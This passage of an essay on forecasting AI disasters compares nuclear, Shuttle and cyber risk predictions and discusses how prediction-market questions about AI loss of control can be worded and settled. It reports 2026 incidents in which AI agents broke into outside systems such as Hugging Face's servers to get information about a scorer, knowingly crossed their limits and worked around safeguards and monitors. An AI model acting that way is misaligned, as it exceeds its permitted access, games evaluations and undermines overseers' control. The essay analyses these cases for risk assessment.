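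The accident could belong to either class. Fuel melted, which Rasmussen's team had treated as the dangerous event, but they expected a molten core to melt through the concrete floor eventually, and this one stayed inside the reactor vessel. If the accident counts as a core melt, either the study underestimated the risk or an unlikely event happened. If it was a lesser accident, it had a 13% chance of happening, so it was only mildly surprising.

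One accident can't settle the true rate. A single core melt in 400 reactor-years is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a rate anywhere from one in 72 reactor-years to about one in 16,000, so WASH-1400's figure lies just outside the range. The accident is harder to reconcile with *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, an industry reply to the reviewers, which concluded that WASH-1400's results were most likely 12 times too pessimistic. If that applied to core melts, the chance of one by March 1979 would have been about one in 600.

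A forecaster in 1975 could have ignored the diagrams and used the flat-prior formula for events that have never happened. After 200 reactor-years without a core melt, the formula gives a 50% chance of one in the next 200, while WASH-1400 gives 1%. The formula looks better for core melts, but it would also have given a 50% chance of an accident that killed thousands of people, which did not happen.

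The study was more useful as a list of ways reactors can fail. It included a relief valve failing to close, with a failure rate taken from real valves, and warned that operators would have to act to prevent a meltdown. It also found that small leaks and routine disturbances contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe. But researchers and regulators kept concentrating on the large break and assumed that equipment designed for it would also handle a small leak. According to the commission's staff, the regulator had taken the study as confirmation that it was doing good work.

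The method helped where engineers acted on its detailed findings. It exposed a weak point at the Surry plant in Virginia, and a change in inspections there made one major type of accident 20 times less likely.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, and wrote an appendix to its report titled *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about one in 100 per flight, mostly from working engineers, to one in 100,000, from managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

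The Shuttle's two boosters had a good reference class in earlier solid-fuel rockets. The range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 flights of these rockets and found that 121 had failed, about one in 25. Feynman thought one in 50 was a reasonable failure rate for a mature rocket, leaving out the early flights of each new design. With great care, the rate might fall below one in 100, but probably not to one in 1,000. At one in 50 per booster, about one in 25 Shuttle flights would have a booster failure.

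NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people. They wrote in 1985 that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They seem to have treated the need for a safe vehicle as evidence that the Shuttle was safe.

NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and retired the fleet in 2011 after 135 flights. The table shows how likely this record was under each estimate, if the risk was the same on every flight.

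| Chance of losing a Shuttle, per flight | At least one loss in 25 flights | At least two losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 0.025% | Less than one in a million |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 22% | 39% |
| 1 in 25 (two mature boosters) | 64% | 97% |

The loss of Challenger was therefore about 900 times as likely on the engineers' figure as on the managers'. Someone who had thought the two figures equally plausible should have been about 99.9% sure after the accident that the engineers were nearer the truth. One accident was enough to show this because the two figures were so far apart. We could learn little from a single outcome about the market on Toews's prediction, because the probabilities we compared there were close together.

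The estimate based on the record of rocket boosters was also fairly accurate, though too pessimistic. It put the risk at one loss in 25 flights, which would have meant about five lost Shuttles over the whole programme. The actual rate was one in 67, about 2.7 times lower than that estimate and 1,500 times higher than the managers' estimate. NASA later recalculated the risk of the early flights and also found it had been far higher than its managers believed.

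Engineers also disagreed with each other, so it would be too simple to conclude that engineers are right and managers are wrong. For the main engines alone, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated one failure in 10,000, while those at NASA's Marshall centre estimated one in 300. Feynman also spoke to engineers after the accident, when hindsight may have raised their estimates of the risk, though hindsight doesn't affect the count of rocket failures.

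Challenger was lost because hot gas burned through a rubber O-ring seal in one of its boosters. Gas had damaged these seals on several earlier flights, and each safe return made managers more willing to accept the damage. Feynman compared this reasoning to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. On one flight, the gas had eroded a seal to a depth of one-third of its radius. Tests had shown that a seal would fail only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. But the designers had not intended the seals to erode at all, and nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight.

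Columbia was lost after foam from its fuel tank struck a wing, as had also happened on earlier flights. In *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traces both the Challenger and Columbia accidents to a similar history of decisions inside and outside NASA, made worse by poor communication between levels of the agency.

### Twenty-five years of cyber Pearl Harbor

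The security consultant Winn Schwartau warned the US Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991. Politicians, companies and journalists repeated the phrase through the 1990s, and in 2012 the defence secretary, Leon Panetta, used the newer "cyber Pearl Harbor" in a speech. *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, a study of the phrase between 1991 and 2016, found that it kept much the same meaning, a cyberattack with catastrophic physical effects. Government officials were mainly responsible for spreading the fear. They were often vague about who would attack and often gave no evidence.

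Unlike Rasmussen's team, they had no published calculation behind the warning, and they usually gave no date or probability. If the chance of such an attack had been 10% a year, there would have been only a 7% chance of going 25 years without one. At 2% a year, the chance would have been 60%. The 25 years without an attack are therefore strong evidence against the claim that one was imminent, but very weak evidence against the claim that one was possible and worth preparing for.

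Several attacks might count as the predicted event.

| Attack | Why it might count | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power grid, 2015 and 2016 | Hackers cut off electricity | The power returned within hours |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Malicious software spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and did an estimated $10 billion of damage | It mostly wiped computers and disrupted business, with little physical destruction |
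| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | A major US fuel pipeline closed for days, and petrol ran short | Criminals wanted a ransom, and the company closed the pipeline itself |

None of these was a catastrophe of the kind officials had described. But NotPetya cost about ten times California's financial threshold for a catastrophic AI risk, so anyone who had predicted a billion-dollar cyberattack would have been right. The Ukrainian attacks most resemble what officials described, because they hit a power grid, and the pipeline closure is closest to what Americans feared would happen in their own country. People could cite the same three cases as evidence that the prediction had come true or that it hadn't.

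The computer scientist Dorothy Denning made an early attempt to set a threshold. According to *Unpacking cyberterrorism discourse*, she told a congressional panel in May 2000 that cyberterrorism should involve violence against people or property, or at least enough harm to generate fear. Severe economic loss would qualify, but a costly nuisance would not. NotPetya seems to meet this test because of the economic loss it caused. But Denning was defining terrorism, and her test doesn't specify how much economic loss counts as severe.

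The Pearl Harbor metaphor may also have drawn attention to the wrong danger. After 2016, many people argued that American officials had been watching for attacks on power stations when Russia interfered in the presidential election. Lawson and Middleton (2019) suggest in *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* that a real attack is more likely to begin with an ordinary email, and that what follows will probably differ from the familiar scenarios.

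But the warnings were also meant to persuade. The Atlantic Council's *Hazard, Outrage and Panetta’s Cyber Speech* treated the Pearl Harbor image as a useful way to alert Americans who weren't yet convinced of the need for new laws or better defences. The Mercatus Center's *Beyond Cyber-Doom* called such scenarios unrealistic. If the warnings led power companies to improve their defences, they may have helped prevent the event they described. Amodei's warning might have the same effect.

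### How far the comparisons apply to AI

Predictions about AI differ from these cases in how well people know the possible causes of a disaster, what they can count, what forecasters stand to gain, and whether people will agree on the result.

| | Reactors | Shuttle | Cyber Pearl Harbor | AI loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known failure paths | Most, though not their true frequency | Some, including the seals | Many scenarios, few worked out | Some, from tests and the 2026 incidents |
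| Countable exposure | Reactor-years | Flights | None | No agreed unit |
| What forecasters stood to gain | Showing that reactors were safe | Keeping the Shuttle flying | Support for laws and defences | Motives in both directions |
| Agreement on the outcome | On the accident, but not on its class | Complete | None | None so far |

The reactor case supports writing down the steps that lead to an AI disaster, even when nobody can put reliable numbers on them. WASH-1400 had identified the kind of accident that happened at Three Mile Island, although its estimate of the total risk may have been wrong. Analysts applying the same method to Amodei's scenario would ask which barrier gives the most protection and how often it fails. For July 2026, their answer would have included the chain-of-thought monitors that OpenAI had left switched off. A company could improve its monitoring without knowing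 whether the total risk was 1% or 10%.

The analogy with reactors fails where the agents themselves act, because an agent, unlike a valve, can look for ways around a safeguard, as the agents in the Hugging Face case did with OpenAI's fixes. An agent that has beaten one safeguard may use what it learned to beat the next, so multiplying the safeguards' failure rates would greatly underestimate the risk.

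The Shuttle comparison fits better on the treatment of warnings. OpenAI's on-call staff let the June test run continue after seeing a departure from the intended behaviour that had so far done little harm, much as NASA's managers had seen with the seals. This supports treating each unexplained breach as a reason to raise a risk estimate, whatever damage it did. The comparison can't be used to work out how much to raise it, because AI has no equivalent of the 2,900 rocket flights.

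Counting flights also worked because a Shuttle flight in 1985 was much like one in 1984. Even then, the risk changed as engineers fixed faults. Feynman reported about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running the main engines, 13 of them in the first half of that time. A technology can become safer this way if its design stays the same. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a new model may bring new faults before people have found all the old ones. But better monitoring and isolation carry over between models, so the risk need not return to its starting level each time.

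Past forecasters seem to have erred in the direction that suited them. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, some officials wanted fault trees to prove that reactors were safe, and WASH-1400's summary presented its low probabilities with more confidence than the data justified. NASA's managers also played down the risk of their own program. The officials who warned about cyberattacks wanted protection from other people's weapons, and they exaggerated how soon an attack would come. AI executives both run the technology and warn about its dangers, so we can't tell from these precedents whether their predicted dates are too early or too late.

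These cases also cannot show that forecasters generally underestimate risk. People remember WASH-1400 and the Shuttle estimates partly because accidents followed, and an equally confident estimate for a machine that never failed would attract little interest today.

Of these technologies, cyber is the closest to AI in how hard it is to agree on whether the predicted disaster has happened. Everyone could see that Challenger had been destroyed, but people already disagree about whether the Hugging Face intrusion was a loss of control. If they never settle what would count as the first serious incident, people could go on making the prediction for decades, as they have with the cyber one, with some taking each new attack as confirmation and others dismissing it. The cyber record is weaker evidence that AI warnings are false. *Fear, Uncertainty, and Dread* (Gomez and Villar, 2018) points out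 that offensive cyber operations had had only limited success over the previous decade, but people planned those operations. In the AI case, the attackers may be agents whose skill is growing quickly and whose developer doesn't intend an attack.

Two of the three histories also give a reason to doubt that the first AI disaster will take the form people expect. Reactor researchers prepared for a large pipe to break, but the accident involved a small leak. American officials prepared for attacks on power stations, but faced election interference instead. The company planners in Curi's report expect a cyberattack on banks, power or water. In *The first big AI disaster is yet to happen*, Goedecke guessed in June 2025 that the first one would probably involve an agent too, but in an office. He imagined a government or company connecting it to a debt-recovery, healthcare or landlord system, where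 it would wrongly pursue people for money, refuse them cover or evict them. Such harm could spread across thousands of separate cases before anyone recognised them as a single incident.

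## How can a prediction be worded so that it can be settled?

If a disaster were spread over thousands of wrongful evictions and refused claims, as Goedecke imagined, forecasters would argue about whether it was one incident and what day it happened. Careful wording can prevent some of these arguments but not all of them, because nobody can list every possible case in advance. Even sites that settle thousands of questions a month run into disputes.

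### Why people disagree about the answer

Traders on Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* argued over its option on misaligned agents, which required someone to demonstrate malice "unambiguously". One trader objected that evidence about AI is never direct and unambiguous, and asked whether the market's creator would accept evidence good enough for most people or insist on an investigator's sworn statement that the AI was responsible. The trader suggested starting the question with "Will I believe that", so that people would at least know they were betting on one person's judgement.

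The creator replied that the wording was only meant to exclude speculation and rumours, and that official confirmation of the AI's direct involvement would be enough. But confirming that an AI was involved is much easier than proving malice, so it was still unclear what the option on misaligned agents required. That option's price on Manifold was 38% in April 2025 and 47% a month later, under the same rules. Nobody could tell how much of either price reflected a forecast about agents and how much reflected a guess about how the creator would resolve the question.

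A malice test would also give odd results. The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted intentionally, since they recognised that they were crossing limits, but they did it to get information about a scorer, which few people would call malice. Gruetzemacher separates adversarial loss of control, in which an AI sets out to undermine people's control, from accidental loss of control. An accidental case could involve a group of agents that compete for electricity or money too quickly for anyone to step in. A malice test would exclude that disaster however much harm it did.

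Asking what caused the harm is easier, though people and agents often cause it together. The play-money market *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* requires that the incident "should not have happened if the AI wasn't involved". This test works for an aircraft that an AI flies into a hill, but less well for a cyberattack, because by 2027 most attackers will probably use AI for something, and skilled people could have carried out many of the same attacks by hand. The market's creator plans to void cases that fall between an AI-led campaign and one in which people used AI as a tool.

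For loss of control, it seems better to compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had stayed within its limits. Suppose a criminal tells an agent to steal from one bank, and the agent also brings down the payment network that connects the bank to 200 others. The theft is misuse. The network's collapse is a loss-of-control incident if the criminal told the agent to leave the network alone, and arguably also if the criminal never mentioned it.

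The judge also needs to know how sure to be. Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* requires a "preponderance of the evidence", the usual standard in American civil courts, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. This is more realistic than "unambiguously" when the logs are incomplete.

It can also be unclear whether damage done during a test counts. The 2025 question excludes damage to testing equipment, and gives a broken robot arm and a crashed test car as examples. Hugging Face's servers were not testing equipment, so on a literal reading the exclusion wouldn't apply to them. But a judge could decide that it was meant to cover anything that goes wrong during a test, which would exclude nearly every break-in of 2026. A rule based on who owned the damaged system, rather than why the agent was running, would avoid this dispute.

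Often only the developer has the evidence. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed a break-in, so if the company had kept quiet, a judge would have had no evidence to rule on. A public register might help, but there may not be one in time. Metaculus' *Will the US government maintain a public list of incidents* (2025) gave a 58.5% chance that the American government would have a list of AI safety incidents at the start of 2030.

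Relying on one outside source is also risky. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog post about prediction markets, describes a bet on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. Under the rules, the Institute for the Study of War's maps would decide the outcome. Hours before the market settled, the institute's map falsely showed the town as captured. The market paid out on "Yes", and the Russian advance then disappeared from the map. The institute said the advance had been added without approval and dismissed a staff member.

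### The bitcoin sale that came to light a day late

Polymarket, the site that hosted the Myrnohrad bet, takes real money in the form of cryptocurrency. In 2026 it hosted a bet on whether MicroStrategy, a company now called Strategy that holds a large stock of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May and reported the sale to the US securities regulator on 1 June.

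On Polymarket, a proposed outcome stands unless someone challenges it within a set time. Only about 1.5% of proposals are challenged, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). Holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA settle disputes by vote. People who hold more UMA get more votes, and those who vote for the losing side forfeit some of their holdings.

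Users challenged two proposals to settle the Strategy question as "No", so it went to a vote. Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* points out that the question was explicitly about when the sale occurred, not when the company announced it. But Polymarket added a note that nobody had confirmed a sale within the market's timeframe and that later confirmation did not qualify. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* reports that people had traded more than $60 million on the question, and that voters could choose "No" based on the announcement, "Yes" based on the event, or "Too Early" if they found the rules too vague.

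The market settled as "No", although the sale had happened before the deadline. Haberler's *Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı* (2026) reports that two investors then sued Polymarket.

Polymarket has some reason for its position, since a market has to stop accepting evidence at some point, but the rules should give that date before anyone bets. Researchers also have to decide which date counts. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket's prices, dates each event by the first web report that meets the market's rule. That makes sense in a study of how traders react to news, but a forecast about AI agents should be settled by what the agents do, not by when a company publishes a report.

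The vote also shows that a neutral judge is hard to find. Crypto Valley Journal cites a Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that about one in five disputes had a voter with money at stake in the answer. In most disputed markets, more than half the votes came from the ten largest holders. A single judge can also have a stake, even if only in his reputation, as Toews did when he graded his own prediction.

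Another real-money site, Kalshi, has a staff member decide, but different judges can still reach different answers. Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) reports that Polymarket counted the rapper Cardi B's dancing at the Super Bowl as a performance, while Kalshi in effect gave refunds. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* suggests giving straightforward cases to language models and ambiguous ones to humans. If a language model judged a question about loss of control, it might be one made by the company whose conduct is in dispute.

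### How late does the news arrive?

Strategy's announcement came one day after the deadline. News of an AI incident can take months.

| Incident | Happened | Developer found out | Became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 8–13 days |
| First three Claude cases, earliest | April | July | July | 2–4 months |
| OpenAI agent, Australian portal | 18 June | 11 August | 24 September | 98 days |
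| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | September | September | 7–9 months |

In the Australian case, OpenAI took 54 days to notice what its agent had done. The Australian government learned of it 30 days later, on 10 September, and the public 14 days after that. Better monitoring could shorten the first delay, but the other two depend on how quickly people decide to share what they know.

Four cases are too few for a reliable average, and they probably make the delays look too short. An incident from August 2026 that takes nine months to become public can't appear in the table yet, while one that took a week can.

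These delays can make a correct prediction look false. If agents caused a serious incident on 15 September 2027 and the news took 98 days to come out, it would appear on 22 December, ten weeks after the insiders' window closed. A forecaster who had given the incident a 90% chance would get a Brier score of 0.81 at the deadline instead of the correct 0.01. If an incident is equally likely on every day of a year-long window, a 98-day delay would leave 27% of incidents unreported at the deadline, and an eight-month delay would leave about two-thirds unreported.

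A small break-in may remain secret altogether. People would immediately notice a large disaster, such as a blackout or widespread cash machine failures, but they might not know for some time that an AI agent had caused it or, as at Hugging Face, whose agent it was. The cost would also take months to add up.

A question should therefore have a waiting period after its window closes. During that time the judge can still answer "Yes" if new evidence shows that the event happened inside the window, but can't yet answer "No". Twelve months would cover every delay in the table with some margin. But it would also keep traders' money tied up for another year, which distorts prices and may put some people off betting.

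Manifold's market on a $100 million loss of control in 2026 requires someone to document the incident publicly by 31 December. It has no waiting period after that date, so a December incident that came to light in January 2027 would not count, however much damage it did.

### Two versions of the insiders' claim

The wording of a question can change how it is settled. In January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid. Digi24's *De ce refuză Polymarket să platească pariuri de 10 milioane de dolari* reports that within hours Polymarket settled a question about US forces in Venezuela as "Yes". But it refused to pay people who had bet that the United States would "invade". According to Quartz, the rules for that bet required an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". The facts were public in both cases, and the answers differed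 only because the second question was stricter.

The insiders' "major event" can also be worded as a broad question or a strict one. Curi doesn't say exactly what they meant by it, so the thresholds below are one possible reading.

| | Broad question | Strict question |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An AI agent gets into a computer system that belongs to someone other than its developer or operator, without the owner's consent | AI agents act outside their authorised limits and harm people outside the company that runs them |
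| Threshold | One system in everyday use, or one non-public record | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured; or over $1 billion in losses, including lost business; or a million people without banking, internet, power or water for 24 hours |
| Causation test | Nobody told the agent to target that owner | The harm would have stayed below the threshold if the agents had kept within their limits |
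| Evidence | A published account from the developer, the owner or a public body | An official investigation, or two technical reports by organisations independent of the developer |
| Judge | Three people named in advance, with no bet on the answer and no financial tie to an AI company; the majority decides what is more likely than not | The same three people |
| Closing date | Event from 9 October 2026 to 9 October 2027 | The same |
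| Waiting period | "Yes" at any time, "No" only after 9 October 2028 | The same |

Tests count in both questions if they harm a real outsider. An agent that attacks only its own developer can't satisfy either one.

The incidents of 2026 happened before this window opened, but the same rules can be applied to the year before it. The Hugging Face intrusion would satisfy the broad question because the agents took control of a server in everyday use, nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and both companies published accounts. The four Claude break-ins also seem to satisfy it, because Anthropic had told its models to break into fictional networks, not the real companies they reached. The UK AI Security Institute's case would fail because no attempt succeeded. The result for the Australian case would depend on whether the agent got into anything that wasn't already public.

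None of these incidents would meet the strict question's criteria. Nobody died or lost power, and even a hypothetical $100 million clean-up at Hugging Face would be a tenth of the financial threshold.

The broad question is therefore easy to settle but a poor test of insight. If five such incidents a year came from unrelated causes, the chance of at least one in the next year would be 1 − e^(−5), or over 99%. If all four Claude break-ins came from one fault, there would be two independent causes a year, and the chance would still be 86%. If the insiders meant only an incident of this kind, they were predicting something that had already happened several times.

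The strict threshold is partly arbitrary. It excludes an afternoon without online banking and includes a week without water in a large city. It also counts lost business, which California's wording may not. A far higher threshold, such as the $100 billion used by the expert panel in IDM's report, would exclude even NotPetya, which did an estimated $10 billion of damage. Amodei's swarm would pass either threshold, so a forecaster who wants to test his scenario specifically needs a separate question.

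Some insiders may also have had misuse in mind, which the strict question excludes. The judges should separately record any misuse that passes the threshold, so that people can score the claim with or without it.

Disputes would remain, partly because the people who know most about how agents behave often work for AI companies or depend on them for access. A panel with no such ties might have to rely on investigators who have them. A developer might also refuse to release its logs. If the judges then had to answer "No", the developer could make the prediction look false by staying silent. It seems better to let the judges void the question when they can establish the harm but not its cause. However, this would remove some of the hardest cases from forecasters' records, and these may well be the cases in which loss of control matters most.

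### When a warning changes the outcome

Even a perfectly worded prediction can't show what would have happened if nobody had made it. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training after the incidents of summer 2026. The Standard's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risks* reports that in September OpenAI also held back a model more powerful than those it had released. If the next year passes without a serious incident, the warnings may have been a false alarm or may have helped prevent one.

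A simple calculation shows why the outcome can't separate these two explanations. Suppose there are three possibilities, and a forecaster considers each equally likely at the start:

| Possibility | Chance of a quiet year | Probability after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was small all along | 95% | 42% |
| The danger was large, but companies acted on the warnings | 90% | 40% |
| The danger was large, and the companies' response did little | 40% | 18% |

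A quiet year is good evidence against the third possibility, but it barely helps distinguish between the first two. Other evidence could. If developers rerun the old models in a sealed environment with the new safeguards off and the agents still try to break out, the danger was probably real. If monitors at several companies keep stopping serious attempts, the safeguards are probably preventing some incidents.

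Predictions can also make an event more likely, or at least change how it looks. According to Astral Codex Ten, Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reading out words that people had bet he would say. He called it trolling, and the market was tiny, but an employee with a large bet on an AI incident would have a reason to leave a monitor off. An employee who had bet against the incident would have a reason to delay reporting it until after the deadline, though the waiting period makes delay less useful. To reduce the temptation to leave a monitor off, companies could forbid their staff to bet on incidents that they might cause or prevent.

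### What "if" can and can't fix

Forecasters can deal with part of this problem by stating a condition. One question could ask whether the strict event will happen by 9 October 2027 if a leading AI company pauses its most advanced training for at least 30 days before April. A second could ask whether it will happen by the same date if no leading company does so. Only one condition can come true, and traders on the other question get their money back. The gap between the two prices might seem to show how much a pause reduces the risk.

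Astral Codex Ten explains why this can fail, using an example about elections and the economy. Something else may influence both the decision and the result. With AI, companies are more likely to pause when they see something alarming, so a pause may be a sign of danger as well as a protection against it. In this invented example, a pause always halves the risk:

| Next models | Probability | Chance that a company pauses | Risk with a pause | Risk without a pause |
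|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 30% | 80% | 20% | 40% |
| Fairly safe | 70% | 10% | 2% | 4% |

A company pauses in 31% of cases, and in most of those the models are dangerous. Perfectly accurate traders would price the risk at 16% with a pause and 7% without one. Someone who used these prices to make policy would conclude that pausing more than doubles the risk.

Astral Codex Ten proposes fixing this by asking people today what the two conditional prices will be just before the decision. If everyone has learned by then whether the models are dangerous, the average expected prices are 7.4% with a pause and 14.8% without one, which correctly shows that a pause halves the risk.

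But the repair works only if traders know as much as the people making the decision. Astral Codex Ten treats hidden knowledge as a possible weakness and calls its own example of it a stretch. In AI, hidden knowledge is normal, because companies test their models for weeks or months before outsiders see them. If traders know nothing about the new models when the company decides, the repair will leave the prices at 16% and 7%.

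The condition also needs careful wording, because a company might stop one kind of training and continue another, or pause for 29 days. If a pause does happen during the year, the question about a year without one is void, so nobody can check whether its price was accurate.
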